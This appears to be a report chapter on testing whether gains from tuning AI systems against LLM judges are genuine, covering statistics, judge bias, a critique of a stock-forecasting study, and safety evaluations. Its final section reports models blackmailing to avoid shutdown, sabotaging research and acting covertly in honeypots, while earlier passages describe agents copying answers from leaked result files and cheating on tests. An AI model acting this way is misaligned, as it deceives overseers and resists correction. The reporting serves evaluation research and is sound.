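Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were in lists of training questions and their answers. These lists probably didn't cause the gap, because the validation questions were about other topics. Even on the 24 training questions, the new prompt gained only 0.090, with an uncertainty of about ±0.13 because the test was so small. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing the best of seven prompts by a noisy judge's scores on 24 tasks.

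New data can't expose a flaw that affects scores on both the old and new data, such as the judge's biases. Scoring the same replies again won't reveal those biases either. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judges gave identical scores on three tries for 97% and 92% of replies, but their scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.28 and 0.34.

The search and test tasks can also share a flaw. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, found one in LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of advanced mathematics. Some questions include an option stating that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. This option was correct every time it appeared, in 21 of the 35 questions used for the search and 53 of the 124 test questions. All three optimizers in the study found the pattern. With one of the resulting harnesses, a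 small model got all 53 of those test questions right but only 22 of the other 71, so its overall test score of 60% is weak evidence of its mathematical ability.

Another harness succeeded in 93.3% of the held-out games in ALFWorld, a simulated household, without ever calling the language model. It was a fixed program with a list of where objects are usually found. The researchers had kept some types of task and some rooms out of the search, but the simulator's objects and rules were the same everywhere. The gain was therefore real within ALFWorld, though the program would probably be useless in other environments.

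### A judge from another model family

Judges tend to be too confident in answers from their own model family, according to *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026). Rescoring the old and new versions with a judge from another company can show whether a gain depends on this bias or on other quirks of the judge used during tuning.

In the deep-research study, the agent, the optimizer and the judges all came from OpenAI, so Lumer and colleagues rescored 12 test tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On those tasks, the gain was 0.129 under Claude and 0.069 under the original judges. This gives no sign that the original judges favored their own model family, but 12 tasks is a very small sample. If gains vary between tasks as much as they did on the main test set, each figure has a standard error of about 0.09, so neither is clearly above zero.

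Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, trained a small model with GPT-5.4 as the judge and found that the gains in answer quality persisted under two judges not used in training. The gains were modest, with GPT-5.4 preferring the trained model's answers to the original's 52% to 59% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

An outside judge can still share the tuning judge's mistakes, as GPT-4.1 did when it preferred the deceptive replies in Liu and colleagues' experiment. It may also be too weak to detect a real gain. Landesberg compared five judges from four families at picking the best of four replies. The best judge, GPT-5.2, captured 69% of the possible improvement over a random choice, and the weakest, Llama-3.3-70B, captured 19%. To capture half the improvement, a judge needs a correlation of roughly 0.4 with the reference labels among replies to the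 same prompt. Three of the five judges reached that level.

A judge that worked well on the old version of a model may be worse on the new one. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from weaker models and tested them on answers from stronger ones in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. On competition mathematics, accuracy fell for every judge and every training method.

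### Blind human ratings

People can catch mistakes that all the judges share. For a fair comparison, raters should see replies from both versions in random order.

Lumer and colleagues made a more limited check. One of them labeled 48 citations without seeing the judges' decisions. The judge of factual support agreed with the human label 80% of the time, and it was too lenient in seven of its nine errors. This check is useful for assessing the judge, but it doesn't test the gain, because an overall agreement rate wouldn't show whether the judge was more lenient toward citations from the new prompt. Testing the gain requires human ratings of both versions.

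Human raters have biases too, and they may lack the necessary expertise. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a study in which language models were better than crowdworkers at judging empathy in text chats. Some "human" labels can also come from a model. In Wahi's code-quality tests, senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model tuned to match the engineers scored the other 39.

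### An outcome that no judge decides

Confident writing doesn't affect a program that checks whether a link works. In the deep-research study, the average share of working links rose from 82.7% to 91.3% on 200 test tasks. Bias in a language-model judge can't explain that increase, so it is some of the best evidence that the agent really improved. But working links were part of the reward, so this isn't an independent measure, and a link can work without supporting the claim.

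Many objective outcomes have the same weakness. They usually cover only part of what people want, and a system can do well on them for the wrong reasons. LiveMath has an answer key and ALFWorld has a program that checks whether the task is done, yet both rewarded shortcuts. Outcomes from real use, such as whether a customer writes again, are harder to satisfy with a shortcut, but they arrive slowly and depend on much besides the reply.

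### The same updates without the judge's signal

A gain can be real even if the judge's scores did not cause it, because a capable optimizer may write a better prompt whatever scores it receives. To check for this, developers can run the loop again for the same number of rounds with random scores in place of the judge's, then test both final versions with an independent measure. If both improve equally, the judge's scores contributed nothing to the gain. Kumar and colleagues used a simple control of this kind when they told a model to revise its answers without giving it any feedback.

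Lumer and colleagues weakened the judge's signal by giving GEPA only a single number, without the usual comments on each part of the reward. The average change on 120 test tasks was −0.021, compared with +0.075 with the comments. Each condition had two runs. One of the single-number runs never accepted a change, so the negative average comes from the other, which lost about 0.04, or only about 1.5 standard errors. These results are better evidence that the single number produced no gain than that it did harm.

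They also removed the memorized answers from the winning prompt and kept its general rules, such as citing one source per claim. On 100 test tasks, the rules alone gained 0.047, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt. The researchers conclude that a person could have achieved most of the improvement by writing the prompt by hand. That may be true, but the rules came from the optimized prompt, and the interval around 0.047 includes zero.

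Extra computation needs its own control, because a new harness may simply call the model more often. Ding and colleagues divide a gain into three parts:

1. They give the old harness as much computation as the new one uses. Its improvement is the part due to computation.
2. They look for shortcuts in the new harness and disable them. The resulting drop is the part due to overfitting.
3. Whatever is left is the most that could be a general improvement.

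One harness for fixing software bugs solved 13 more of 48 search tasks than the original harness. Based on the published percentages, three of the 13 came from extra computation and three from a rule that favored small fixes, because the successful fixes in the search tasks had been small, leaving seven that came from neither. Across 21 settings with significant gains, detected shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%.

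An AI agent looks for the shortcuts and a person reviews what it finds, so some shortcuts may go unnoticed. Even a large remainder doesn't guarantee that a gain will transfer. In two of the software settings, the remainder made up the whole gain, but the new harness did worse than the old one on held-out tasks.

### Damaged inputs and planted cases

Developers can also test the judge by damaging replies in a known way. Suppose a judge scores the support assistant's replies separately for accuracy and politeness. The developers take 50 good replies and put a wrong refund amount in each. The accuracy score should fall and the politeness score should stay the same. If neither falls, the judge isn't checking the amounts. If both fall, the judge isn't scoring the two qualities separately. The study of a stock-forecasting controller tuned by three judges used six perturbations of this kind.

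One of Wahi's judges gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, even though the program never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. A human expert gave the program 1. This check could have exposed that serious weakness in advance by adding the same fault to sound code.

Deliberate damage is often easier to spot than the differences that matter. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad reply to each set of four, the judge's correlation with the reference labels rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge had not improved. Leaving out ties, it ranked 98% of pairs correctly when one reply was the bad one, but only 68% when both were ordinary. Deliberate damage also covers only the faults that developers think of, and optimization may produce others.

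Testers can also check whether agents have access to the answers by planting a case whose reference answer honest work would never produce. One of Wahi's contract cases, included by accident, required the agent to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation. Agents that passed it had copied the answer from old result files. Across six sets of tests, agents with access to such files always scored 100%, while agents taking the same tests in a clean environment scored between 35% and 89%. Wahi now plants a case like this in each set.

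An agent that copied only some answers could avoid detection by failing the planted case. The check also misses systems that exploit the judge or the tasks without seeing any answers. For LiveMath, developers would need the opposite kind of planted case, a question where the familiar option appears but is wrong.

### How many cases settle a gain

All these checks can fail if there is too little data. Wahi would defend a claim of generalization only for the largest run, because its gains were similar on the 81 training cases (11.1 points) and the 19 test cases (10.5 points).

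The test gain is a net two cases. When both versions are tested on the same cases, only those that one version passes and the other fails can show a difference. If the versions are equally good, each of these cases is equally likely to favor either version, which is the basis of the *sign test*. At best, the new version gained two cases and lost none. The chance that both would favor the new version is ½ × ½ = ¼, and the chance that both would favor the old one is also ¼, so the two-sided p-value is 0.5. If the new version gained three cases and lost one, p is 0.625.

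The similarity of the two gains adds little evidence that the improvement is real. With 19 cases, the gain can only move in steps of 5.3 points, so 10.5 was the closest it could come to 11.1. If two results had changed, each equally likely to improve or worsen, the test gain would have been 10.5 points a quarter of the time. Wahi also reports that repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case. This makes it less likely that the gain came from randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't show what would happen on 19 other cases. With no losses, six gains are needed to bring p below 0.05 (to 0.031), so the smallest gain that 19 cases could establish at that threshold is 32 points.

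To find the number of cases needed for a smaller gain, let g be the true gain and c the share of cases on which the two versions differ. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, developers need about

n = 7.85 × (c − g²)/g²

cases, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². In Lin and colleagues' video experiments, the median edit to the whole harness changed 11% of the answers. At that rate, a 5-point gain requires

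n = 7.85 × (0.11 − 0.0025)/0.0025 ≈ 340

cases. If the versions differ on 25% of cases, it requires about 780. Testing the versions on separate cases would take about 1,250 for each version, assuming pass rates of 70% and 75%. The software library *evalci* does calculations of this kind, and uses simulation when the versions tend to fail on the same cases. It also adjusts p-values when developers make several comparisons, including those they might have preferred not to report.

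These numbers assume independent cases. If cases come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, developers need

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as many. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment with 13 repeats of each programming task. This factor, called the design effect, ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At 12.4, thirteen repeats provide hardly more information than one, so the way to get a clearer answer is to add tasks.

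The 500 test tasks in the deep-research study covered 254 topics, so they weren't fully independent either. But the average reward rose on 166 topics and fell on 80, and a sign test that counts each topic once gives a p-value far below 0.001. The gain under the original judges is well established, but the test doesn't show whether those judges were right.

### Correcting a judge with a few human ratings

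Human ratings are expensive and judge ratings are biased, but developers can combine them. In *prediction-powered inference*, the judge marks a large set of replies, and both people and the judge mark a small random sample. The sample shows how far the judge is off on average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate for pass/fail marks:

corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on the large set − average of (judge's mark − human mark) on the small set

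A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The estimate of what the human raters would say is right on average, even if the judge is poor.

Take the support company whose judge reported a gain of 10 points when blind human ratings showed 3. Suppose the judge marks both versions on 2,000 unseen conversations, and people and the judge both mark them on another 200. The judge turns out to be 5 points too generous to the old version and 12 points too generous to the new one:

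| | Judge, 2,000 conversations | Judge's excess, 200 conversations | Corrected pass rate | Standard error | Standard error from 200 human ratings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60% | 5 points | 55% | 1.9 points | 3.5 points |
| New version | 70% | 12 points | 58% | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |

The correction recovers the gain of 3 points. Without using the pairing, that gain has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the company can't yet rule out zero gain. A test on the judge's raw marks would have wrongly put the gain at 10 points, with a standard error of 1.5 points that made the result look conclusive.

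Arawjo found in simulations that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk was greatest when the judge and the human raters agreed almost perfectly, plausibly because even a small consistent bias becomes statistically significant when a judge makes few random errors. Arawjo recommends at least 15 human labels, and considers a judge worth using when the square of its correlation with human ratings is at least 0.4, and too poor to help when it is below 0.2.

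The human ratings have to cover both versions. If the company rated only the old version's replies and subtracted 5 points from both pass rates, it would still report a gain of 10. Another common correction does even worse here. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of good replies it passes) and specificity (the share of bad replies it fails):

corrected pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

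On the old version, the judge's sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 89%. Applying these figures to the new version gives a pass rate of 66% and a gain of 11 points, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected gain of 10. Fiedler (2026) gives an example with real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On a set of biology questions, correcting two models' scores with labels from only one of the models made the better model look clearly worse.

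The labels used for the correction also have to be ones that weren't used to tune the judge. After Wahi tuned a judge's prompt on a small set of repositories, the judge exactly matched 80% of the scores in that set but only 52% of the scores across all 54 repositories.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that using human ratings to correct a judge's scores is more precise than using the same number of ratings to measure the system directly, but only under some conditions. The correction can also be used for measures other than pass rates. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search engines, where people rate single documents but developers need a score for each query, and validates the method on a public benchmark and in a live trial.

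### From results to conclusions

The table assumes that developers compared the old and new versions on the same cases. "No gain" means that the interval is narrow enough to exclude any gain worth having, since a wide interval around zero doesn't show whether there was one.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Gain on validation data, no gain on unseen data under the same judge | Selection bias or overfitting to the validation data |
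| Gain on unseen data under the tuning judge, no gain under a capable outside judge or human raters | Evaluator overfitting |
| Gain under both judges, no gain under blind human ratings | The judges probably share a mistake |
| Gain under human ratings, no gain in the real outcome | The ratings miss something that matters in use, or the test cases differ from real ones |
| Gain only on cases with a recognizable pattern, or none once a shortcut is disabled | The system has learned the benchmark |
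| Real gain, but the old version does as well with equal computation | The improvement comes from computation |
| Real gain, but random scores produce an equal one | The improvement is real, but the judge's signal didn't cause it |
| Damaged replies keep their scores | The judge can't measure that quality, so its scores for it don't count |
| The system passes a planted case | The answers have probably leaked, so no score counts until developers find the leak |
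| The interval for the gain includes both zero and a worthwhile gain | Undecided; collect more independent cases |
| Gain on unseen data under blind human ratings and in the real outcome, larger than in the controls | A real gain for cases like those tested |

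## A stock-forecasting controller tuned by three judges and then frozen

Many studies that tune a system with judges also use judges for the final test. In May 2026, three researchers at the University of Ottawa reported an experiment that used judges only for tuning. They tuned a program that forecasts share prices, froze it, and compared its forecasts with actual prices in later years. The forecasts had improved. Most of the design is sound, but some of the published figures are hard to reconcile.

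### The forecasting system

The researchers' first system, in *Stock Market Prediction Using Node Transformer Architecture Integrated with BERT Sentiment Analysis* (2026), combined market data with the mood of social media posts. Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman (2026), in *Adaptive Regime-Aware Stock Price Prediction Using Autoencoder-Gated Dual Node Transformers*, then added a controller. They used daily data on 20 large US companies, with 1982–2010 for training, 2011–2016 for validation and the years from 2017 for testing. The system makes each forecast as follows:

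1. A neural network trained on calm markets compresses the day's data and tries to reconstruct them. A large reconstruction error means an unusual day.
2. If the error exceeds a threshold τ, the system labels the day abnormal.
3. Two forecasting networks, one trained on ordinary days and one on abnormal days, each predict a future closing price.
4. The system blends the two predictions, giving the ordinary-day network a weight of α and the other 1 − α.

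The controller adjusts only τ and α, each by up to 0.1 a day. If the two networks predict $100 and $98, an α of 0.75 gives a forecast of $99.50 and an α of 0.25 gives $98.50. The controller learned from this reward:

reward = −RMSE − 0.5 × (1 − DA) − 0.1 × |change in τ|

RMSE is the root-mean-square forecasting error, and DA is the share of forecasts with the right direction. The controller was therefore aimed at accurate forecasting before any judge was involved.

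The controller keeps adjusting both settings during the test. When markets crashed in early 2020, it lowered τ from above 0.70 to about 0.35, which sent most stocks to the abnormal-day network. Like Sharma's controller, it still counts as frozen, because the rule that turns market data and the previous day's errors into adjustments doesn't change.

### From scores to a penalty

In the follow-up study, the researchers recorded the controller's decisions and grouped them into five-day episodes. Three judges (GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored each episode from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. Three dimensions started below 3. The scores for those three come from the situations in which the controller was weakest, such as changes in market conditions:

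| Dimension | What earns a high score | Setting penalized | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime detection | Labels fit the state of the market | τ | 3.8 | Within 0.2 |
| Routing | Blending fits the label | α | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Adaptation | Prompt, proportionate adjustments | Both | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Risk calibration | More caution in volatile markets | τ | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Strategy coherence | No contradictory decisions | Both | 3.4 | Within 0.2 |
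| Error recovery | Correction within two days | Both | 3.2 | Within 0.2 |

Each dimension below the threshold θ = 3 reduces the controller's reward by

penalty = λ × w × max(0, θ − s)

Here s is the dimension's average score, and λ = 0.15 sets the strength of the feedback. The weight w is the correlation between that dimension's scores and the Sharpe ratio over the next 20 trading days. For risk calibration, w is 0.55 and the penalty is 0.15 × 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.074. The three penalties add up to about 0.16. At the system's average error and accuracy, the ordinary reward is about −0.97, so the judges' penalties are a modest part of the total.

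The researchers ran three cycles of 40 trading days each at the end of the validation period. In every cycle, the system made forecasts, the judges scored the eight episodes, and the controller trained on those 40 days with the penalty in place. After the third cycle, the researchers froze all the weights.

They also checked whether the judges could tell the dimensions apart. They corrupted each of 60 episodes in six ways, each aimed at one dimension. One corruption reversed the normal and abnormal labels but left the reconstruction errors unchanged, and another held τ and α fixed for all five days. The targeted score fell by 1.6 to 2.4 points, while the other five fell by 0.2 to 0.5 on average.

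The judges were therefore reacting to particular faults. But a reversed label contradicts two numbers in the same record, so a few lines of code could find it, and the judges' instructions explain how to compare those numbers. As with Landesberg's deliberately bad replies, detecting obvious faults is weak evidence that a judge can rank ordinary cases.

Across 200 uncorrupted episodes, the overall score had a correlation of 0.72 with the Sharpe ratio over the next 20 days. However, each record given to the judges also includes the system's error over the previous 20 days and the VIX, an index of expected market volatility. The judges may have given low scores when recent errors or volatility were high, and because those conditions often persist, this could explain some of the correlation. This is an inference from the format of the records. The researchers could test it by checking how well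 the recent error alone predicts the Sharpe ratio.

### The test on later years

In the test period, the average one-day error fell from 0.61% of the share price to 0.54%, and the proportion of correctly predicted directions rose from 71% to 74%. The Sharpe ratio rose by 18%, with a 95% interval from 8.2% to 27.4%. The error fell by 17.3% in volatile markets and by 7.8% in calm ones. The researchers then applied three standard tests for comparing forecasts.

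The *Diebold–Mariano test* checks whether one forecaster is more accurate on average. It takes the difference between the two versions' squared errors for each stock and day, then divides the average difference by a standard error that allows for correlation between neighboring days. If the two versions were equally accurate, the result would fall outside ±2 only about 5% of the time. Across all 20 stocks it was −7.83, where a negative value favors the tuned version. The difference was significant for 18 individual stocks after correcting for the 20 tests. The weakest result was −1.74, which is significant only in a one-sided test.

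The *Giacomini–White test* checks whether the advantage depends on conditions known in advance, in this case whether the system labeled the day normal or abnormal. The tuned version was better on both kinds of days, but its advantage in squared error was about three times as large on abnormal days (0.043 versus 0.014).

The *model confidence set* compares several versions at once, repeatedly discarding one that is significantly worse than the others until no significant differences remain. The researchers entered five versions: the original, the version after each of the three cycles, and a control with λ = 0, which had as many training steps as the third-cycle version but no penalty from the judges. At 90% confidence, only the second- and third-cycle versions remained. The test rejected the control at the 99% level.

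### What the design gets right

The study's main strength is that it measures forecasting error, which doesn't depend on the judges. If the controller had only learned to produce records that judges like, its test error wouldn't have fallen. Forecasting error isn't a fully independent measure, because it was part of the controller's reward and helped the researchers choose λ. But that tuning can only overfit to the validation years, and the overfitting would show up as higher error in the later test years.

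The researchers tried three wordings of the judges' prompt, using only validation episodes, and the average score differed by just 0.14 points between wordings. For the final comparison, they froze both versions and gave them identical inputs.

The λ = 0 control addresses the objection that any extra training on late 2016 would have helped. A shorter account of the experiment leaves this possibility open. It also describes the third-cycle controller as the only version evaluated on the test set, whereas the fuller account reports test results for all five. The additional tests don't compromise the result if the researchers had chosen the third cycle before running them, as their description implies.

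### Figures that don't fit together

The unmodified system should have the same test results in both papers, but it doesn't. Its test results in the follow-up match the validation results instead:

| | Original paper, test | Follow-up, validation | Follow-up, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning: one-day error | 0.59% | 0.61% | 0.61% |
| Before tuning: correct direction | 72% | 71% | 71% |
| Before tuning: five-day error | 1.05% | 1.02% | 1.02% |
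| Before tuning: 20-day error | 1.55% | 1.52% | 1.52% |
| After tuning: one-day error | – | 0.54% | 0.54% |
| After tuning: correct direction | – | 74% | 74% |

The difference from the original paper could simply be the result of a longer test period, which would change the averages slightly. Al Ridhawi and colleagues ended their test data in March 2025, after about 2,070 trading days. The follow-up counts 2,267 test days, which is roughly the number up to the end of 2025.

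The matches between validation and test are harder to explain. The researchers report standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03 points for the one-day validation errors and 2 points for direction. With standard errors that large, a given one-day figure would match to the last digit only about 13% to 20% of the time, even if the two periods were equally difficult. They weren't, since the test years include the 2020 crash. The figures are related, so we can't multiply these chances, but it is still surprising that all six match. The simplest explanation is that figures from one period ended up in the results for the other. This is an inference that could be checked against the daily forecasts.

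Another table in the follow-up seems to mix results from the two periods. The researchers describe its last row, for the unmodified system, as a validation result. But all 20 figures in the other four rows, for simpler systems, match the original paper's test results.

The significance tests have a similar problem. In a paired comparison, the t-statistic equals the effect size (the average difference divided by its standard deviation) times the square root of the number of pairs. For the one-day error, the reported t-statistic of 4.82 and effect size of 0.31 imply (4.82/0.31)² ≈ 242 pairs. The other three comparisons imply between 231 and 248 pairs. A daily comparison over the test period should have more than 2,000 pairs.

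The episode counts also disagree. The method description lists 70 episodes from calm markets, 90 from intermediate ones and 40 from volatile ones, while the results table lists 82, 74 and 44. Both add up to 200. This doesn't affect the forecasting test, but it is another sign that the published numbers may not all come from the same run.

### An error less than half the random walk's

The follow-up compares the system with a *random walk* forecast, which predicts that tomorrow's price will equal today's. The random walk's average error was 1.34%, and the tuned system's was 0.54%. The ratio of the system's root-mean-square error to the random walk's was 0.74/1.51, or 0.49, which would mean the system explains about three quarters of the variance in daily price changes (1 − 0.49²). Daily price changes for large, heavily traded companies are close to unpredictable, so this result alone is a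 reason to look for a leak.

Using prices from the day being forecast would be enough to produce an error this small. If a price moves as a continuous random walk from one close to the next, guessing the midpoint between the day's high and low gives a root-mean-square error of √(1 − ln 2) ≈ 0.55 times the random walk forecast's. The system's ratio was 0.54 before tuning. The similarity doesn't show that the system used those prices, and the midpoint would probably get the direction right more than 71% of the time. But a small mistake in dating the inputs, such as a moving average that includes the next day's price, could reduce the error by a similar amount.

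The reported Sharpe ratio, 1.61 for the tuned system on validation data, adds to the doubt. Someone who traded one stock every day in the forecast direction and was right 74% of the time, regardless of the size of the move, would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 6.6 before costs if returns followed a bell curve. Spreading the money over 20 stocks would raise it further. A trading rule that makes little use of the forecasts could explain the gap, but otherwise the reported accuracy and Sharpe ratio are hard to reconcile.

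The original paper describes many precautions against look-ahead bias, which *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026) defines as using information not available at decision time. Al Ridhawi and colleagues split the data by date, scaled test inputs using averages from the training years, filled gaps in the test data with earlier values only, and stopped the networks from attending to later days. These are the right precautions, but none of them would detect an input with the wrong date.

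They acknowledge two weaknesses, neither of which would explain the small error. The system uses volatility percentiles from the whole training period, so it has some look-ahead in the training years but not in the test. The companies also come from the current S&P 500, so firms that failed or left the index are missing. This probably makes "up" a better guess than it should be, but always guessing "up" was right only 54% of the time, and the random walk forecast was tested on the same 20 companies.

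The time of day at which a forecast is made also matters. *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* (2026) gives its models the day's opening price and therefore labels their predictions as same-day forecasts made after the open. In the Ottawa system, the equivalent detail is the cutoff for each day's social media posts. A midnight cutoff would include reactions to company results released after the market closed. The first paper in the series reports that social media sentiment reduced the error by 25% around earnings announcements, so the cutoff could affect the results on those days, but it couldn't explain a small error throughout the year.

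Freezing the system can't reveal a leak of this kind because the leak is frozen with it. The leak would lower both validation and test error for the old and new versions. Comparing the versions would still be fair in a narrow sense, but the improvement might disappear once the leak was fixed.

### Did the judges cause the gain?

If there is no leak and the test figures are correct, the λ = 0 control shows that the version trained with the penalty forecasts better than the one trained without it. It doesn't show that the content of the judges' scores mattered. Testing that would require a control with random scores.

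The researchers say that they averaged the scores over judges and episodes in each cycle before applying the penalty. That would make the penalty the same for every day in the cycle. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which adjustments earn the most, so it couldn't teach the controller to act differently. Either the penalty did vary between days or actions, or something else caused the improvement.

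One possible source is luck in training. The three forecasting tests allow for variation between test days but treat each version as fixed, so they can't show whether another training run with the same penalty would also beat the control. The control may also have been unusually poor. The test statistic against the third-cycle version was 11.62 for the control and 9.07 for the original system, which suggests that extra training without the penalty made the forecasts worse.

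The researchers argue that the pattern of the gains suggests the judges helped cause them, since the weak dimensions improved and forecasts improved most in volatile markets, where the judges had found the most faults. But the three cycles covered roughly the second half of 2016, when the VIX hardly ever closed at or above 25, the study's threshold for high volatility. The controller may have learned something general that also helps in a crisis, but it had almost no crisis days to learn from. In a separate comparison on validation data, spreading the penalties evenly over both settings still reduced the error to 0.56%. Directing each penalty at the right setting therefore accounts for at most 0.02 of the 0.07 percentage points gained.

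The judges might also have memorized the markets they were scoring, since their training data may cover both the validation and the test years. They weren't used in the final test, so this couldn't have inflated the test result directly, but it might have led them to favor behavior that would suit 2020. The records offer some protection because the published example contains a price, a trading volume and the VIX but no date or company name, and the recall test in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* relies on giving the model a date. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes other researchers who deliberately withhold names and dates.

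The researchers discuss evaluator overfitting, a "Goodhart-type" risk that the system could "optimize for LLM approval rather than genuine prediction quality". They saw no sign of this, because higher scores came with better forecasts, and they regard the short, separate cycles as a safeguard. They warn that the risk could grow over many more cycles.

The paper reports the judges' scores before and after tuning only for validation data, so it allows only a partial check for overfitting to the judges. In the last cycle, the scores on all three weak dimensions rose by another 0.1 to 0.3 points, while the error fell only from 0.55% to 0.54% and the share of correctly predicted directions stayed at 74%. This could be the start of overfitting or ordinary diminishing returns. Each cycle's figures also come from a separate 40-day period, so some of the change may be due to the market.

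### Runs that would settle the matter

| Doubt | Basis | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The forecasts use later prices | Inference from the size of the error | Replace all data after a given day with random numbers and check that the forecast made that day doesn't change |
| Validation and test figures were mixed up | Inference from the matching figures | Publish both versions' daily forecasts for both periods |
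| Any penalty would have worked, or the training run was lucky | Inference from the design | Repeat the three cycles with several random seeds, using real scores, shuffled scores and no penalty |
| The controller learned to please the judges | Risk acknowledged by the researchers | Have the three judges and an unused one score test-period records from both versions, without knowing which is which |
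| The judges remember the market | Inference from their training dates | Repeat the tuning and the test on data from after the judges' training cutoffs |
| The results depend on companies that survived | Weakness acknowledged in the original paper | Use the companies that were in the index at each date |

The first two are the most urgent, and neither requires new training. Scoring the test period would be cheap, since judging the 200 validation episodes cost about $180. Some of the scores may already exist. The researchers mention an archive of judge outputs for all of 2017–2025, although they report scores only from 2011–2016.

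A live trial would be the most convincing check for a leak, because the closing prices would not exist when the forecasts were made. The researchers would record each forecast before the market opened and compare it with the closing price. If the correctness of forecasts for different stocks on the same day has a correlation of 0.3, then 20 stocks provide the equivalent of about three independent forecasts a day. After 40 trading days, the standard error would be about 4 points, small enough to distinguish 74% accuracy from the 54% of always guessing "up". Confirming the 3-point gain from the judges would take much longer, about 950 independent forecasts or 320 trading days, if the old and new versions differed in correctness on 11% of forecasts.

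## Safety evaluations as held-out tests

New share prices arrive every day, so developers can always test a forecasting system on new data. Safe behavior is harder to test because the worst failures are rare and developers want to find them before release. They therefore put the model in invented situations and observe what it does. Such a *safety evaluation* helps them find faults to fix and decide whether the model is safe enough to release. Once they have used an evaluation to fix faults, it is much less useful for deciding whether to release the model.

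Suppose testers find that the support assistant gives out a customer's address to anyone who claims to be the customer's spouse. The developers fine-tune it on 1,000 conversations in which it refuses, then test it on 200 new conversations with supposed spouses, and it refuses every time. This is good evidence about how it treats people who claim to be a spouse, but weak evidence about how it treats people who claim to be a landlord or a police officer, because every test conversation involves the same kind of situation as the training. To support a broader claim, developers have to hold out whole kinds of situation as well as individual conversations.

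### Training on scenarios like the test

In 2025, Anthropic published fictional scenarios in which models from several companies sometimes misbehaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Researchers call such a scenario a *honeypot*, because it tempts the model to do something wrong. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe what happened when they trained on similar scenarios. They had Claude write tens of thousands of them, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that resisted the temptation. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypot evaluations, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

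| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant resists and gives ethical reasons | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so the training data look quite unlike the test. The last two models did equally well on the honeypots, but the model trained on advice had the best overall score on a broader automated audit. Training on honeypot-like scenarios did not reduce misbehavior on the audit's held-out measures.

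The audit is better evidence than the 1% honeypot rate, because Kutasov and colleagues compared many variants of their training data by honeypot score. That made the honeypots validation data even for the advice conversations. Without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the honeypot rate was 19%.

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on honeypot-like data. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the evaluation. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic had not trained on such data. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison only weakly supports the experiment. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used new scenarios and found four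 further kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

Training a model against one behavior sometimes changes others. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers trained two OpenAI models against a single type of covert behavior and tested them on 26 evaluations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the rate at which the models remarked that they might be in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The researchers think this probably explains part of the improvement. For o3, the remarks could account for at most 4.5 points of the 12.6-point drop in covert actions, though a model can also recognize a test without writing it down.

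In an experiment on automated alignment research, Anthropic withheld some evaluations from the start. Claude proposed training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and privacy violations, and tested each method on public benchmarks. Anthropic then found that the best methods also worked on benchmarks Claude had not seen during the search and on Petri, a tool that simulates long adversarial conversations.

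In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to repair an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. Its best method closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Because this was the best of more than 50 methods, the 65% includes some selection bias unless it comes from withheld benchmarks. Withheld benchmarks must also be kept secure. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts, and Anthropic had recently learned that Claude could take test labels from a remote server.

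### When the model serves its grader

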